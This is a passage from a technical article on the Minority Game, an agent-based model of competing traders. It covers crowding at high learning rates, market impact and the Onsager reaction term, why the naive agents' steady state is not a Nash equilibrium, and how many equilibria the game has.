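| 0.337 | 0.772 | 0.114 | 0.772 | 0.114 |
| 0.307 | 0.516 | 0.242 | 0.793 | 0.103 |
| 0.185 | 0.230 | 0.385 | 0.876 | 0.062 |
| 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.933 | 0.033 |

At α = 0.1, agents who start without preferences lose about 13 times as much as agents who start with strong ones, although the game is perfectly unpredictable in both cases. As α goes to zero, the loss for agents who start without preferences approaches 1/2, only half the coin-flipping level. The early simulations found losses far above the coin-flipping level, growing like 1/α. Such losses cannot occur in any state with H = 0 and independent choices.

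### Why fast learners crowd together

In those simulations the agents always played the table with the higher score, which corresponds to an infinite learning rate. To see what a high rate does, suppose that the actions on some pattern add up to A. Every agent whose tables disagree on the pattern then gives credit to the table that prescribed the minority side. Its $y_i$ shifts by $-\Gamma\xi_i^{\mu}A/P$, and its $m_i$ by $1-m_i^2$ times as much. About N/2 agents have a choice on the pattern, so by its next appearance their combined response has changed the average of A by −kA, where

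$$k = \frac{\Gamma(1-Q)}{2\alpha} .$$

If k = 0.5, the agents remove half of the imbalance. If k = 1.5, they overshoot, but the new imbalance is only half the size of the old one. If k = 3, an imbalance of 10 becomes −20, then 40, and keeps growing until nearly all the agents who can respond do. Each agent tries to join the side that was less crowded last time, and so many do this at once that the side becomes crowded.

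Challet and Marsili observed that, below the critical point, the side that wins on one appearance of a pattern tends to lose on the next.

The imbalance grows when k exceeds 2, which would put the critical learning rate at 4α/(1 − Q). However, other patterns come up between two appearances of the same one, and they shift the same scores. Allowing for this means replacing 1/(2α) by the largest eigenvalue of the couplings $J_{ij}$, which is (1 + √α)²/(2α). The critical rate is then

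$$\Gamma_c = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2(1-Q)} .$$

*Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* (2000) first derived a critical rate for general α. Marsili and Challet print it as 4/[(1 + √α)²(1 − Q)], without the factor α in the numerator. That version would be right if scores changed by A/N each round instead of A/P. But the values they give with one of their plots for α = 0.1, which start at 0.26, include the factor.

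At α = 0.1, Γ_c is 0.26 after an equal start and about 3.5 after a strongly biased one, because agents who seldom switch tables respond less. As α goes to zero, Γ_c falls like 4α after an equal start but approaches 6 after a strongly biased one. Strong initial preferences thus lower the loss and protect the population against crowding.

Marsili and Challet acknowledge that the formula ignores the noise in the scores and does not explain why crowding occurs only below the critical α. At α = 1 it predicts a threshold of about 2.5, yet simulations there show no excess loss at any learning rate.

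### The loss at any learning rate

To include the noise, Marsili and Challet worked out the full distribution of the $y_i$ in the steady state:

$$\mathrm{Prob}(y) \propto \exp\Big\{-\beta\sum_i\big[\ln\cosh y_i-m_iy_i\big]\Big\}, \qquad \beta=\frac{2\alpha N}{\Gamma\sigma^2} ,$$

where the sum runs over the agents who are not frozen, and only values of y that the learning can reach from the initial scores count. Each $y_i$ fluctuates around the value at which $\tanh y_i=m_i$, more widely when β is small. So β acts as an inverse temperature for the population.

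The restriction to reachable values explains why crowding needs few patterns. Above the critical point, the restriction has no effect on the fickle agents, who fluctuate independently. But with 160 agents and 16 patterns, the 160 values of $y_i$ can move in only 16 independent directions, so they have to move together. Two agents whose $\xi_i$ overlap positively tend to lean towards the same tables at the same time, and therefore towards the same sides. This produces the term that Marsili and Challet had added to the formula for σ² to allow for correlated fluctuations.

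The extra term, X(β), depends on β, which depends on σ², which in turn includes X(β). A large loss makes the scores noisier, and noisier scores raise the loss. The loss therefore has to satisfy

$$\sigma^2(\Gamma) = \sigma^2(0) + X\!\left(\frac{2\alpha N}{\Gamma\,\sigma^2(\Gamma)}\right) ,$$

where σ²(0) = N(1 − Q)/2 is the value at the minimum of H.

Marsili and Challet solved this equation numerically at α = 0.1 for populations of 160, 320 and 640 agents with equal initial scores. For each deal of the tables, they found the appropriate minimum of H, sampled the distribution of $y_i$ to get X(β), and then solved for σ². They averaged over 100 deals and compared the results with direct simulations of the game at learning rates from about 0.01 to 100. The two agreed for all three sizes, except that the simulations depended more on population size at high rates. The solution levels off at a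 finite σ² as Γ goes to infinity. A rough estimate of X in that limit gives a loss per agent proportional to 1/α, matching the growth that Savit and colleagues had measured.

For small Γ they also derived a formula:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \approx \frac{1-Q}{2}\,(1+c\,\Gamma), \qquad c = \frac{1-3Q}{4}+\frac{1-Q}{4\alpha} .$$

At α = 0.1 with equal starts, the loss is 0.444(1 + 2.39Γ). This is 12% above its value at the minimum of H when Γ = 0.05, and about 60% above it at the critical rate Γ_c. The crowd effect therefore begins below Γ_c and becomes large at Γ_c.

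The value N(1 − Q)/2 thus holds only for small Γ, and Yeung and Zhang state the same condition. De Martino and Marsili reverse the inequality in a footnote, where they write that the replica approach is correct at η = 0 only when Γ is larger than Γ_c, but it should be smaller.

### Following the game through time

Heimel and Coolen's generating functional also applies in this phase. They derived it for a version of the game in which agents always play the leading table and average their score updates over all patterns. The functional is an average over every possible history of the game, and its derivatives give quantities such as the correlation between an agent's choices at two different times.

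Averaging it over the tables resembles the replica calculation, with time steps in place of replicas. Instead of the overlaps $Q_{ab}$, the result contains two functions of two times. The correlation C(t,t′) is the average over agents of $s_i(t)s_i(t')$. The response G(t,t′) measures how much a small push to the score gaps at time t′ changes the choices at time t. In a very large population the N agents then reduce to one effective agent with a random score gap q:

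$$q(t+1) = q(t) - \alpha\sum_{t'\le t}\big[(1+G)^{-1}\big]_{tt'}\,\mathrm{sign}\,q(t') + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\zeta(t) .$$

The Gaussian noise ζ represents the rest of the population, and C and G determine its strength and its correlations over time. The sum contains the agent's own past choices, which still affect the agent because the others responded to them. C and G must equal the averages over many histories of this one agent, and the method does not require a fractional number of replicas.

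The critical point comes from the long-run average of this equation. Suppose that the effect of a push dies out, so that the responses add up to a finite total χ. If s is the agent's average choice and $\bar\zeta$ the average noise, the gap grows at the rate

$$-\frac{\alpha s}{1+\chi}+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\bar\zeta ,$$

where $\bar\zeta$ has variance (1 + Q)/(1 + χ)². For a fickle agent the rate is zero, so s is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/λ. This is the one-agent problem of the replica calculation again, so it leads to the same critical point.

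Below that point a push can change the final state permanently, and the assumption of a finite χ fails. The equations for C and G remain exact but are much harder to solve. Heimel and Coolen's simulations showed that C settles to a constant plus a part that changes sign at every step, a sign that agents are reversing together. They therefore looked for solutions at very small α in which each agent either keeps one table or switches at every step, and found two kinds.

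In the volatile solution, with φ the fraction of agents who never switch,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \approx \frac{\cos^2(\pi\varphi/2)}{\pi\alpha} .$$

In the calm solution almost everyone sticks to one table, and σ²/N is proportional to α. The volatile solution exists only if the initial gap between the two scores is below 0.242 in their units, or 0.242/α with the scores as defined here. Their simulations were consistent with this threshold, but they could not get reliable results below α = 0.0125.

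Even infinitely fast learners can avoid crowding if they start with strong enough preferences. This is consistent with Marsili and Challet's finding that the loss doesn't depend on the initial $y_i$ at learning rates far above Γ_c. Because $y_i$ contains Γ, a fast learner has a much smaller gap between its scores than a slow learner with the same $y_i$.

This solution of the crowded phase is far from complete. The fraction φ in the volatile solution and the coefficient in the calm one come from simulations. The threshold relies on treating the early stages of the game as a single random kick to the scores. At larger α many agents switch at irregular intervals, so neither description fits them. Coolen's review, *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*, adds that updating scores after every round and updating them in batches give different results below the critical point but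 the same steady states above it.

In *The Minority Game: a statistical physics perspective* (2005), Sherrington showed that computing the effective agent's behaviour numerically reproduces the simulated σ, but he called a complete solution a remaining challenge. In the 2007 talk *Applications of Generating Functional Analysis to Minority Game Models*, Coolen, Papadopoulos and colleagues still listed solving the equations below the critical α as future work.

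A simplified version of the game can be solved exactly. In *Dynamics of a spherical minority game*, Galla, Coolen and Sherrington (2003) replaced each agent's choice between two tables with a real number and fixed only the sum of the squares of these numbers over all agents. *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking* examines this model below its transition at α = 1/2. Throughout that phase, the response is infinite and the final state depends on the initial scores, as in the original game. Simulations in the paper also suggest that oscillations occur only when the initial bias is below a critical value.

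## Why the ground state is not a Nash equilibrium

In both phases, the long-run behaviour of naive agents minimises H. The resulting state isn't a Nash equilibrium, because almost every agent who still switches between tables could raise its average payoff by changing its own $m_i$. The solution shows how much each would gain. The calculations below treat the agents' choices as independent, so they hold above the critical point at any learning rate, and below it when learning is slow.

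### What the scores measure

Let $A_{-i}=A-a_i$ be the sum of everyone's actions except agent i's. If agent i plays table s when pattern μ comes up, it earns

$$-a_{s,i}^{\mu}\,(A_{-i}+a_{s,i}^{\mu}) = -a_{s,i}^{\mu}A_{-i}-1 .$$

The −1 is the agent's loss from taking part, because the agent adds one member to whichever side it joins. This loss is the same for both tables, so only the other agents' actions determine which table is better.

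The score update uses the observed A, which contains the action of the table r that the agent actually played. The credit for table s (leaving out the division by P) is therefore

$$-a_{s,i}^{\mu}A = -a_{s,i}^{\mu}A_{-i}-a_{s,i}^{\mu}a_{r,i}^{\mu} .$$

As in Kets's example, the credit equals the payoff for the table in use, but for the idle table it is 2 too high whenever the two tables disagree. They disagree on about half the patterns, so the agent overvalues its idle table by about 1 per round on average. An agent who plays its first table 70% of the time therefore overvalues that table by about 0.3 per round and its second by about 0.7.

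Write $d_i$ for the true advantage of the first table over the second, averaged over patterns:

$$d_i = -2\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A_{-i}\rangle} .$$

The advantage according to the scores is smaller:

$$-2\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A\rangle} = d_i-2\,\overline{\xi_i^2}\,m_i \approx d_i-m_i .$$

Leaning towards a table reduces that table's apparent advantage by the size of the lean, so the agent's scores tie when $m_i=d_i$. If they tie for an agent who plays its first table 70% of the time, then $m_i=0.4$ and the first table is actually better by 0.4 per round.

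Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law, since a table that does well while unused starts doing badly as soon as the agent uses it. They add that agents who never notice this may be less rational than common sense requires.

Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, imagine an agent who watches the game from outside and works out how much each of its tables would have earned. This agent would do best to enter the game with its best table and stick to it. Once it enters, however, any table it plays earns 1 less per round than it appeared to earn from outside, while the apparent earnings of its idle tables don't include this loss.

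The difference is large for agents with many tables. At H/P = 0.1, a typical value above the critical point, Challet, Marsili and Zhang estimate that an agent would need more than 750 random tables for the best of them to make a profit in play. A naive agent, who mixes its best table with worse ones, would need about 2400, yet its scores would show a profit with more than 8. These figures come from theory, since the populations needed to confirm them were too large to simulate.

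### Why the error does not vanish in a large population

An agent's own action makes up a share of A that shrinks like 1/√N as the number of agents N grows, so ignoring it seems harmless.

But agents choose between their tables based on many rounds, and Challet and colleagues point out that the effect becomes finite after averaging over all the patterns. The bias from the other agents has no systematic relation to a given agent's tables. It favours the first table on some patterns and the second on others, so most of it cancels in the average. The agent's own contribution doesn't cancel, because it always counts against the table in use.

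The table below compares two games at α = 1, where H/N = 0.148. In each, a new agent always plays the first of its two strategy tables. The table shows how much the other agents' biases and the newcomer's own action change the difference between the credits of its two strategy tables, summed over all patterns.

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical bias on a pattern | 3.8 | 38 |
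| Patterns on which the two tables disagree | 50 | 5000 |
| Sum of the others' contributions (random signs) | about 54 | about 5400 |
| Sum of the agent's own contributions (same sign) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Others' contribution, averaged over patterns | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Own contribution, averaged over patterns | 1 | 1 |

The bias is ten times larger in the larger game, but averaging over a hundred times as many patterns with random signs reduces the result by a factor of ten. Both contributions are therefore independent of N. The random scatter of A around its bias doesn't change this, because it averages out over repeated appearances of the same pattern.

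A similar problem arises in another market model, the $-Game of Andersen and Sornette. Its traders score their strategies by imagining that they buy and later sell, without carrying out both trades. According to *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, this makes the market behave very differently from the Minority Game, but the two behave similarly if the traders actually make the trades they use for scoring. Even if each trader's effect on the market is small, the combined effect of all traders ignoring their own can be large.

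### The same correction in spin glasses

Physicists had already met this problem in spin glasses. Suppose we want the average direction $m_i$ of one spin in a magnet whose spins all interact weakly. The simplest approach, naive mean-field theory, adds up the influence of all the other spins, $\sum_j J_{ij}m_j$, and treats the sum as an external magnetic field acting on spin i.

This counts some of spin i's own influence as if it came from outside. Spin i slightly changes the average $m_j$ of each neighbour j, and this change acts back on spin i. As *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) explains, the correct calculation subtracts the part of each neighbour's average that spin i caused, $\chi_jJ_{ji}m_i$, where $\chi_j$ measures how easily spin j responds. The subtraction is called the Onsager reaction term.

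The scaling is much the same as in the game. Couplings in this kind of spin glass are of order 1/√N and random in sign, so the total influence of N neighbours is of order one. Each reaction contains the square of a coupling, which is only of order 1/N, but because the squares are all positive, N of them also add up to order one. *Cavity Method* (2014) obtains the reaction term by adding one new spin to a large system. The new spin shifts all the others, which changes the field acting on it in proportion to its own average direction.

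In their paper on replica symmetry breaking, De Martino and Marsili explicitly compare a spin's influence on itself with an agent's in the game. Agent i's own contribution to A is completely correlated with its action, while the other agents' contributions have no fixed relation to it. The agent's action enters A directly, whereas a spin's influence returns through its neighbours.

Naive mean-field theory gives the wrong magnetisation because it treats a spin's own reaction as an external field. Naive agents, however, do respond to the uncorrected A, so the uncorrected equations predict their behaviour correctly. The correction is needed to work out what they could have earned.

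### How much one agent could gain

Agent i's average payoff depends on its own $m_i$ only through the term

$$-m_i\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A_{-i}\rangle} = \tfrac12\,d_i\,m_i .$$

This is a straight line, so the agent does best at one end, always playing the better table, unless $d_i=0$, in which case the choice makes no difference. A naive agent instead sets $m_i$ equal to $d_i$, or to the nearer of 1 and −1 when $d_i$ lies outside that range. Its behaviour changes gradually with the true advantage, whereas the best reply jumps from one table to the other when the advantage changes sign.

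For a fickle agent, the scores tie, so $d_i=2\,\overline{\xi_i^2}\,m_i$. If this agent always played the table it already favours, while everyone else kept the same $m_j$, its payoff per round would rise by

$$\Delta u_i = \overline{\xi_i^2}\;|m_i|\,(1-|m_i|) .$$

The agent with $m_i=0.4$ uses its second table 30% of the time, and that table is worse by 0.4 per round, so giving it up gains the agent 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per round. Since $\overline{\xi_i^2}$ is about 1/2, the gain is never much more than 1/8. It is about 1/8 for an agent that plays its favourite table 75% of the time, and zero for one that plays both equally, because its tables are then equally good.

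An agent that commits to one strategy stops losing $\frac12(1-m_i^2)$ per round to its own random switching. But its behaviour becomes more predictable and pushes the average of $A$ further in its own direction, so it loses $\frac12(1-|m_i|)$ per round. The gain is larger than the loss unless $m_i=0$ or the agent is already committed.

Frozen agents would lose at least 1 per round by switching to their other table, because their favourite table stays ahead in the scores even though using it lowers its score.

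The replica solution gives the distribution of $m_i$, from which we can compute the average gain over all fickle agents. This gain is half the difference between the averages of $|m_i|$ and $m_i^2$. These averages are 0.475 and 0.307 at α = 1, and 0.492 and 0.325 at the critical point, so the gain is 0.084 in both cases.

| α | Fickle fraction | Mean loss, all agents | Mean loss, fickle agents | Mean gain from committing |
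|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.995 | 0.997 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.078 |
| 1.516 | 0.683 | 0.471 | 0.629 | 0.084 |
| 1.000 | 0.570 | 0.346 | 0.562 | 0.084 |
| 0.3374 | 0.337 | 0.114 | 0.338 | 0.084 |

All losses and gains are per round. Over much of this range of α, the $m_i$ of fickle agents spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, so the gain barely changes. An exactly even spread gives a gain of 1/12, or 0.083. But the losses fall as α decreases, so the gain becomes larger relative to them. One fickle agent could cut its loss by about 9% at α = 10, 15% at α = 1 and 25% at the critical point.

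These are gains for one agent acting alone. We cannot add them up to predict what would happen if all fickle agents committed at once, because each agent's $d_i$ depends on what the others do.

The incentive to deviate remains in the crowded phase, where H is zero and an outsider cannot profit from any pattern. If the average of A is zero on every pattern, the others' combined actions must average to exactly the opposite of agent i's average action. The others have adapted to the agent's bias by favouring the opposite side, so the agent can gain by choosing its own favoured side more often. For slow learners who start with equal scores at α = 0.1, the average gain is 0.078, compared with an average loss of 0.444.

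In a large game, an agent would have trouble learning this from its own payoffs. Suppose the agent with $m_i=0.4$, in a game with 1000 agents and 1000 patterns, ignores the scores and compares its average payoffs when using each table. Market impact causes no error in this comparison, but payoffs fluctuate by about 19 from round to round, and the true difference is only 0.4. The agent would have to play about 10,000 rounds before the statistical error in the measured difference fell to 0.4.

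### A game with three patterns

A game small enough to work out by hand shows how the scores keep an agent from its best choice. It has three equally likely patterns. Agent 1 holds the tables (+,+,+) and (−,−,−), each of which gives the same side on every pattern. Agent 2 always plays (+,+,−).

The average of A is $m+1$ on the first two patterns and $m-1$ on the third, where m is agent 1's $m_i$. The predictability is therefore

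$$H = \frac{2(1+m)^2+(1-m)^2}{3} .$$

H is smallest at m = −1/3, where it equals 8/9. There, agent 1 plays its second table two thirds of the time. Because its tables disagree on every pattern, its random switching adds 1 − m² = 8/9 to the total loss, so σ² = 16/9. Each agent loses half of this, 8/9 per round.

Agent 1's payoff at any m is −1 − m/3, since when it plays +, its action matches agent 2's on two patterns and opposes it on one. Its best choice is therefore m = −1, which means always playing the second table. This raises its payoff from −8/9 to −2/3, a gain of 2/9, which matches the formula with $\overline{\xi_i^2}=1$.

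The scores prevent agent 1 from settling there. The next table shows the average credit per round that each of agent 1's tables receives (before the division by P) and the payoff it would actually earn.

| | First table (+,+,+) | Second table (−,−,−) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit while agent 1 plays the first table | −4/3 | +4/3 |
| Credit while agent 1 plays the second table | +2/3 | −2/3 |
| True payoff | −4/3 | −2/3 |

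Suppose agent 1 has just settled on its second table. On the first two patterns the agents choose opposite sides, so A = 0 and neither table's score changes. On the third pattern both choose −, so A = −2. The second table then loses 2 points, and the first gains 2 because it prescribes +, the side nobody chose. If agent 1 had actually played +, it would have earned 0, because the two agents' choices would have cancelled out (A = −1 + 1 = 0).

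The gap between the scores therefore moves by 4/3 per round towards the first table. Agent 1 soon switches to it, and the agents then choose the same side on the first two patterns. The second table gains 2 points each time one of these patterns occurs, and the gap moves back by 8/3 per round, twice as fast. The scores can stay level in the long run only if agent 1 uses the second table twice as often as the first, which gives m = −1/3.

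At this point both tables have an average credit of zero, so both appear to break even, but agent 1 actually loses 8/9 in every round. Each table scores well only while agent 1 is using the other. The true payoffs in the last row never change, and the second table's is higher by 2/3 per round.

Agent 1's move to its best reply raises H from 8/9 to 4/3, because agent 1 then cancels less of agent 2's bias. But the move also ends the random switching, so σ² falls from 16/9 to 4/3. Agent 2's payoff rises from −8/9 to −2/3, although it plays as before.

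### What happens if the others keep learning

In the actual game, the other agents would keep learning after one agent committed to a table, and their learning would increase that agent's gain.

The cavity argument shows why. Other agents counteract part of any push on A, leaving a fraction 1/(1+χ). If a fickle agent commits to its favourite table, the other agents lean away from the sides that table prescribes, making those sides less crowded. Once they have finished adapting, the agent's average loss is

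$$\frac{1-\frac12|m_i|}{1+\chi} ,$$

where $m_i$ is its value before it committed. At α = 1, committing reduces the average fickle agent's loss from 0.56 per round to 0.48 while the others hold still, and to 0.33 after they adapt.

Challet, Marsili and Zhang found a related result for agents who hold only one table, whom they call producers, after companies that use a market for their ordinary business instead of speculating on it. Producers cannot learn, and they lose 1/(1+χ) per round on average, which agreed with simulations of mixed populations. At α = 1 this is 0.43, less than the average fickle agent loses, so a single agent who threw away one of its two tables at random would, on average, do better than one who kept switching between them. At α = 10 both lose about 0.90, but at the critical point the producer breaks even and the fickle agent loses 0.34.

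Challet, Marsili and Zhang neglect the other agents' reaction in their basic account of market impact. They tested this approximation by adding one agent with the best possible table to a game with 101 agents, and found that the reaction hardly affected H except near the critical point. But this test doesn't measure the reaction's effect on payoffs. H is a total for the whole population, so a change of order one in it is easy to overlook, even though that change is large compared with one agent's average payoff.

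### Stable, individually optimal and best for the group

Saying that the agents have settled at an optimum could mean any of three things. A state is stable under naive learning if the scores give no agent a reason to change its $m_i$, which happens at the minimum of H. It is individually optimal, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent could raise its true payoff by changing only its own $m_i$. It is best for the group if no other state has a lower σ².

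The linear payoff closely links the last two. Agent i's payoff contains the average product of its action with each other agent's action. The group's loss contains every such product twice, once for each member of the pair. So if one agent changes its behaviour and gains 0.1 per round, the group's loss falls by 0.2, and the others together also gain 0.1. (Challet and colleagues print this relation without the factor of 2.) A state with the lowest possible σ² is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that benefited the agent making it would lower σ² further.

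The reverse isn't true, and neither property has to coincide with stability under naive learning. The next table covers the three-pattern game and the earlier one-pattern game, in which each of two agents can choose either side and $H=(m_1+m_2)^2$.

| State | Group's loss σ² | Stable under naive learning | Individually optimal | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, $m_1=m_2=0$ | 2 | yes | yes | no |
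| One pattern, $m_1=\frac12$, $m_2=-\frac12$ | 3/2 | yes | no | no |
| One pattern, $m_1=1$, $m_2=-1$ | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Three patterns, $m=-\frac13$ | 16/9 | yes | no | no |
| Three patterns, $m=-1$ | 4/3 | no | yes | yes |

The first row is the coin-flipping equilibrium, and both agents would do better if they permanently chose opposite sides. In the second row, either agent could gain 1/4 per round by committing. In the last row, agent 1 is using its best table and the group does as well as it can, but with naive scores the agent would soon switch to another table.

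Marsili and colleagues stress that agents do reach Nash equilibria if they use the same learning rule but give each table the payoff it would really have earned. The difference between the ground state and a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't come from trial-and-error learning itself. But these agents need more information than those in the original game, who see only which side won. When the two sides are nearly equal, that isn't enough for agents to tell whether their own switch would have changed the winner.

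A state that no agent wants to leave isn't necessarily good for the group. *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game* (Tyagi, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant with many locations, in which each agent can move between only two of them and prefers the less crowded one. In simulations, even the best methods for avoiding crowds eventually freeze in arrangements where no agent can gain by moving alone, although the agents are spread much less evenly than they could be.

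This can happen with only three agents. Suppose Ann and Ben are at location 1 and could each move to location 2, where Cat is alone. Cat could move to location 3, which is empty. If only Ann moves, she shares location 2 with Cat instead of location 1 with Ben, so she gains nothing. If only Cat moves, she is still alone, so she gains nothing. But if Ann and Cat both moved, all three would be alone.

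In that example, the agents' interests are compatible and they only need to coordinate. Marsili and colleagues found a conflict of interest when they considered how many tables an agent would want to hold. As long as some patterns favour one side, an agent with more tables can exploit the bias better, so each has a reason to acquire more. But the critical α rises by about 1/2 for each extra table per agent, from 0.34 with two tables to 0.84 with three and 1.34 with four. At α = 1, a population with three tables each is still above its critical point, while one with four is in the crowded phase. Further tables then increase the group's loss, which approaches the coin-flipping level even for slow learners. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each person benefits from using more of a shared resource until their combined use ruins it.

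## The Nash equilibria and how many there are

The two-agent games above had at most three Nash equilibria. In a large game the number grows exponentially with the population, and finding the best one is much harder than finding the ground state of naive agents.

### Choosing a side freely

Suppose first that agents have no tables and simply pick a side. Besides coin-flipping, where σ² = N, the near-even splits are then equilibria, with σ² = 1 when N is odd. Their number is

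$$2\binom{N}{(N-1)/2}\approx 2^N\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi N}} ,$$

so each additional agent nearly doubles it. (In Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, the printed number is half as large, because it leaves out the choice of which side is the smaller one.)

There are also equilibria with losses in between. Suppose 60 of 101 agents commit to a side, 30 to each, and the other 41 flip coins. For a coin-flipper, everyone else's actions add up to zero on average, so both sides are equally good. For a committed agent, the others have one more agent on the opposite side on average, so it does best to stay on its side. The group loses 41 per round on average.

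Even with σ² = 1, there are infinitely many equilibria. Put 50 agents on each side and let the last one pick its side with any probability. The last agent loses 1 whatever it does, and no other agent gains by switching sides. Bottazzi and colleagues mention that there are infinitely many mixed equilibria, although they later give a theorem that coin-flipping is the only equilibrium. Their proof covers only symmetric equilibria, because it assumes that each agent's probability equals the average of the others'.

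They also point out that the near-even splits are not strict equilibria. In a strict equilibrium, every agent would lose by changing its behaviour, but here the members of the majority would neither gain nor lose. Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, study a repeated game in which players see the attendance figures and choose a probability of switching sides. Once the split is as even as possible, a majority member who expects the minority to stay put cannot win by moving, but might win by staying if someone else moves. So everybody stays, and the majority loses for ever. They call this a trapping state and propose a different solution concept, the co-action equilibrium, which avoids it and gives every agent a higher expected payoff.

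If agents can choose a side separately for each of P patterns, any combination of near-even splits, one per pattern, is a Nash equilibrium. For 101 agents and 34 patterns, the number of such combinations has about a thousand digits.

### Choosing between two tables

An agent with two tables can only decide how often to play each, and a near-even split on every pattern is usually out of reach. The link between its payoff and the group's loss still identifies the equilibria. When one agent changes its behaviour and the others do not, the loss falls by twice what that agent gains, so its average payoff $\bar u_i$ changes by

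$$\Delta\bar u_i = \Delta\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right) .$$

The game theorists Monderer and Shapley call a function with this property an exact potential. The game with tables is therefore a potential game, like the single-round game, for any deal of the tables and any number of players.

A state is thus an equilibrium exactly when no agent can lower σ² by changing its own $m_i$. Written out in terms of the fields and couplings,

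$$\sigma^2 = \overline{\Omega^2}+\sum_i\overline{\xi_i^2}+2\sum_i h_i m_i+\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}\,m_i m_j .$$

Unlike H, σ² has no terms in $m_i^2$, so it is linear in each $m_i$ and can have a unique minimum only at an end of that variable's range. Every strict equilibrium is therefore a corner of the configuration space, where each agent always plays the same table. In a large game, any one agent is unlikely to have an exact tie between its two tables, so agents are indifferent much less often at these corners than in the near-even splits.

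Every local minimum of σ² is an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not local minima. In the earlier game with one pattern and two agents, where σ² = 2 + 2m₁m₂, coin-flipping is an equilibrium. But if the agents lean in opposite directions by 0.1 each, σ² falls from 2 to 1.98. The state is a saddle point, where σ² is at a minimum along one direction and a maximum along another.

The same holds for any equilibrium in which two or more agents mix their tables. Each of these agents must be indifferent between its tables, so the linear terms in their $m_i$ vanish and only the couplings between them remain. The coupling matrix has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless all the couplings vanish, at least one eigenvalue is negative, and the mixing agents can lower σ² by changing their $m_i$ together along the corresponding eigenvector.

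De Martino and Marsili's statement that agents play pure strategies at every Nash equilibrium is true of local minima but not of equilibria in general. Marsili and colleagues more carefully restrict themselves to strict equilibria. Mixed equilibria need not be rare. Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti proved in 1993 that, apart from exceptional games with ties, a game with n pure equilibria has at least n − 1 mixed ones. Learning agents would not stay in a mixed equilibrium, though, because even the smallest joint shift in their strategies would move them away from it.

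### How low the loss could be

Minimising σ² gives the loss in the best equilibrium. The replica calculation for H needs only one change. Since σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2, each agent's $m_i$ now also contributes $-m_i^2/2$ to the energy, and the one-agent problem becomes to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1+\chi}\left[\frac{s^2}{2}-\frac{x\,s}{\lambda}\right]-\frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad -1\le s\le 1 .$$

The coefficient of s²/2 is now −χ/(1+χ), which is negative, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is always at an end. Every agent is frozen, with s equal to the sign of x. Then Q = 1, λ = √(α/2), and the average of x s is √(2/π). The equation for χ becomes

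$$\frac{\chi}{1+\chi}=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}} ,$$

and the formula H/N = (1+Q)/[2(1+χ)²] gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi\alpha}}\right)^2 .$$

At α = 1 the loss is 0.190, compared with 0.346 for naive agents. The loss reaches zero at α = 1/π ≈ 0.318, and the solution exists only above that value.

Marsili and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of tables. The 1/√π in it is 0.564, the average of the larger of two standard Gaussian numbers. This becomes 0.846 for three tables and 1.029 for four, so at α = 1 the formula gives a loss of 0.024 with three tables and zero with four. In their simulations, which used 128 patterns and averaged over 100 deals, the formula was already close to the loss at a typical equilibrium, especially when agents had few tables.

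The formula is only a lower bound, however, because it assumes replica symmetry. De Martino and Marsili demonstrated the failure by computing the entropy at zero temperature, which is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy configurations, divided by N. In terms of χ, their result is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\frac{\chi}{1+\chi}-\ln(1+\chi)\right] ,$$

which is −0.133 at α = 1. With 100 agents, that would mean about two millionths of a configuration. A negative entropy is not always absurd, since the replica calculation lets each $m_i$ vary continuously, and a continuous region can have a volume below 1. But the minima of σ² are corners, and one cannot have fewer than one corner. The entropy is negative at every α above 1/π, and it approaches −0.08 when α is very large, so replica symmetry fails everywhere.

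The cause is the agents with x close to zero. Their two tables are almost equally good, so a tiny perturbation makes them switch. Many such agents can switch together and reach a different state with nearly the same loss.

### Counting the equilibria

De Martino and Marsili then counted the equilibria directly, following a method that Bray and Moore had developed for spin glasses. Take a corner, where agent i always plays table $s_i$. The agent has no reason to switch if

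$$1-2\,s_i\,\overline{\xi_i A}\;\ge\;0 ,$$

where the 1 stands for $2\,\overline{\xi_i^2}$. In words, the idle table may look better than the one in use, by naive scoring, as long as the difference is no more than 1 per round. That is exactly how much naive scoring overrates an idle table. Naive agents would stay at a corner only if no idle table looked better at all, a much stricter condition.

The number of equilibria is the number of corners, out of $2^N$, at which all N agents satisfy this condition. De Martino and Marsili wrote each condition as a factor that equals 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, averaged the product over the tables, and evaluated the result with the saddle-point method. The average number of equilibria grows like $e^{N\Sigma}$, with

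$$\Sigma=\frac{\alpha\gamma(2-\gamma)}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}+\ln\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\,u\right), \qquad u=\frac{\gamma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}} ,$$

where γ is the solution of

$$\sqrt{\pi\alpha}\;\gamma\,(1+\mathrm{erf}\,u)=\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}\;e^{-u^2} .$$

The printed version of the last equation is missing the √π, which follows from differentiating the paper's expression for Σ. At α = 1, γ is 0.536 and Σ is 0.206. The next table gives values for other games. The last column is $e^{100\Sigma}$, so it ignores factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

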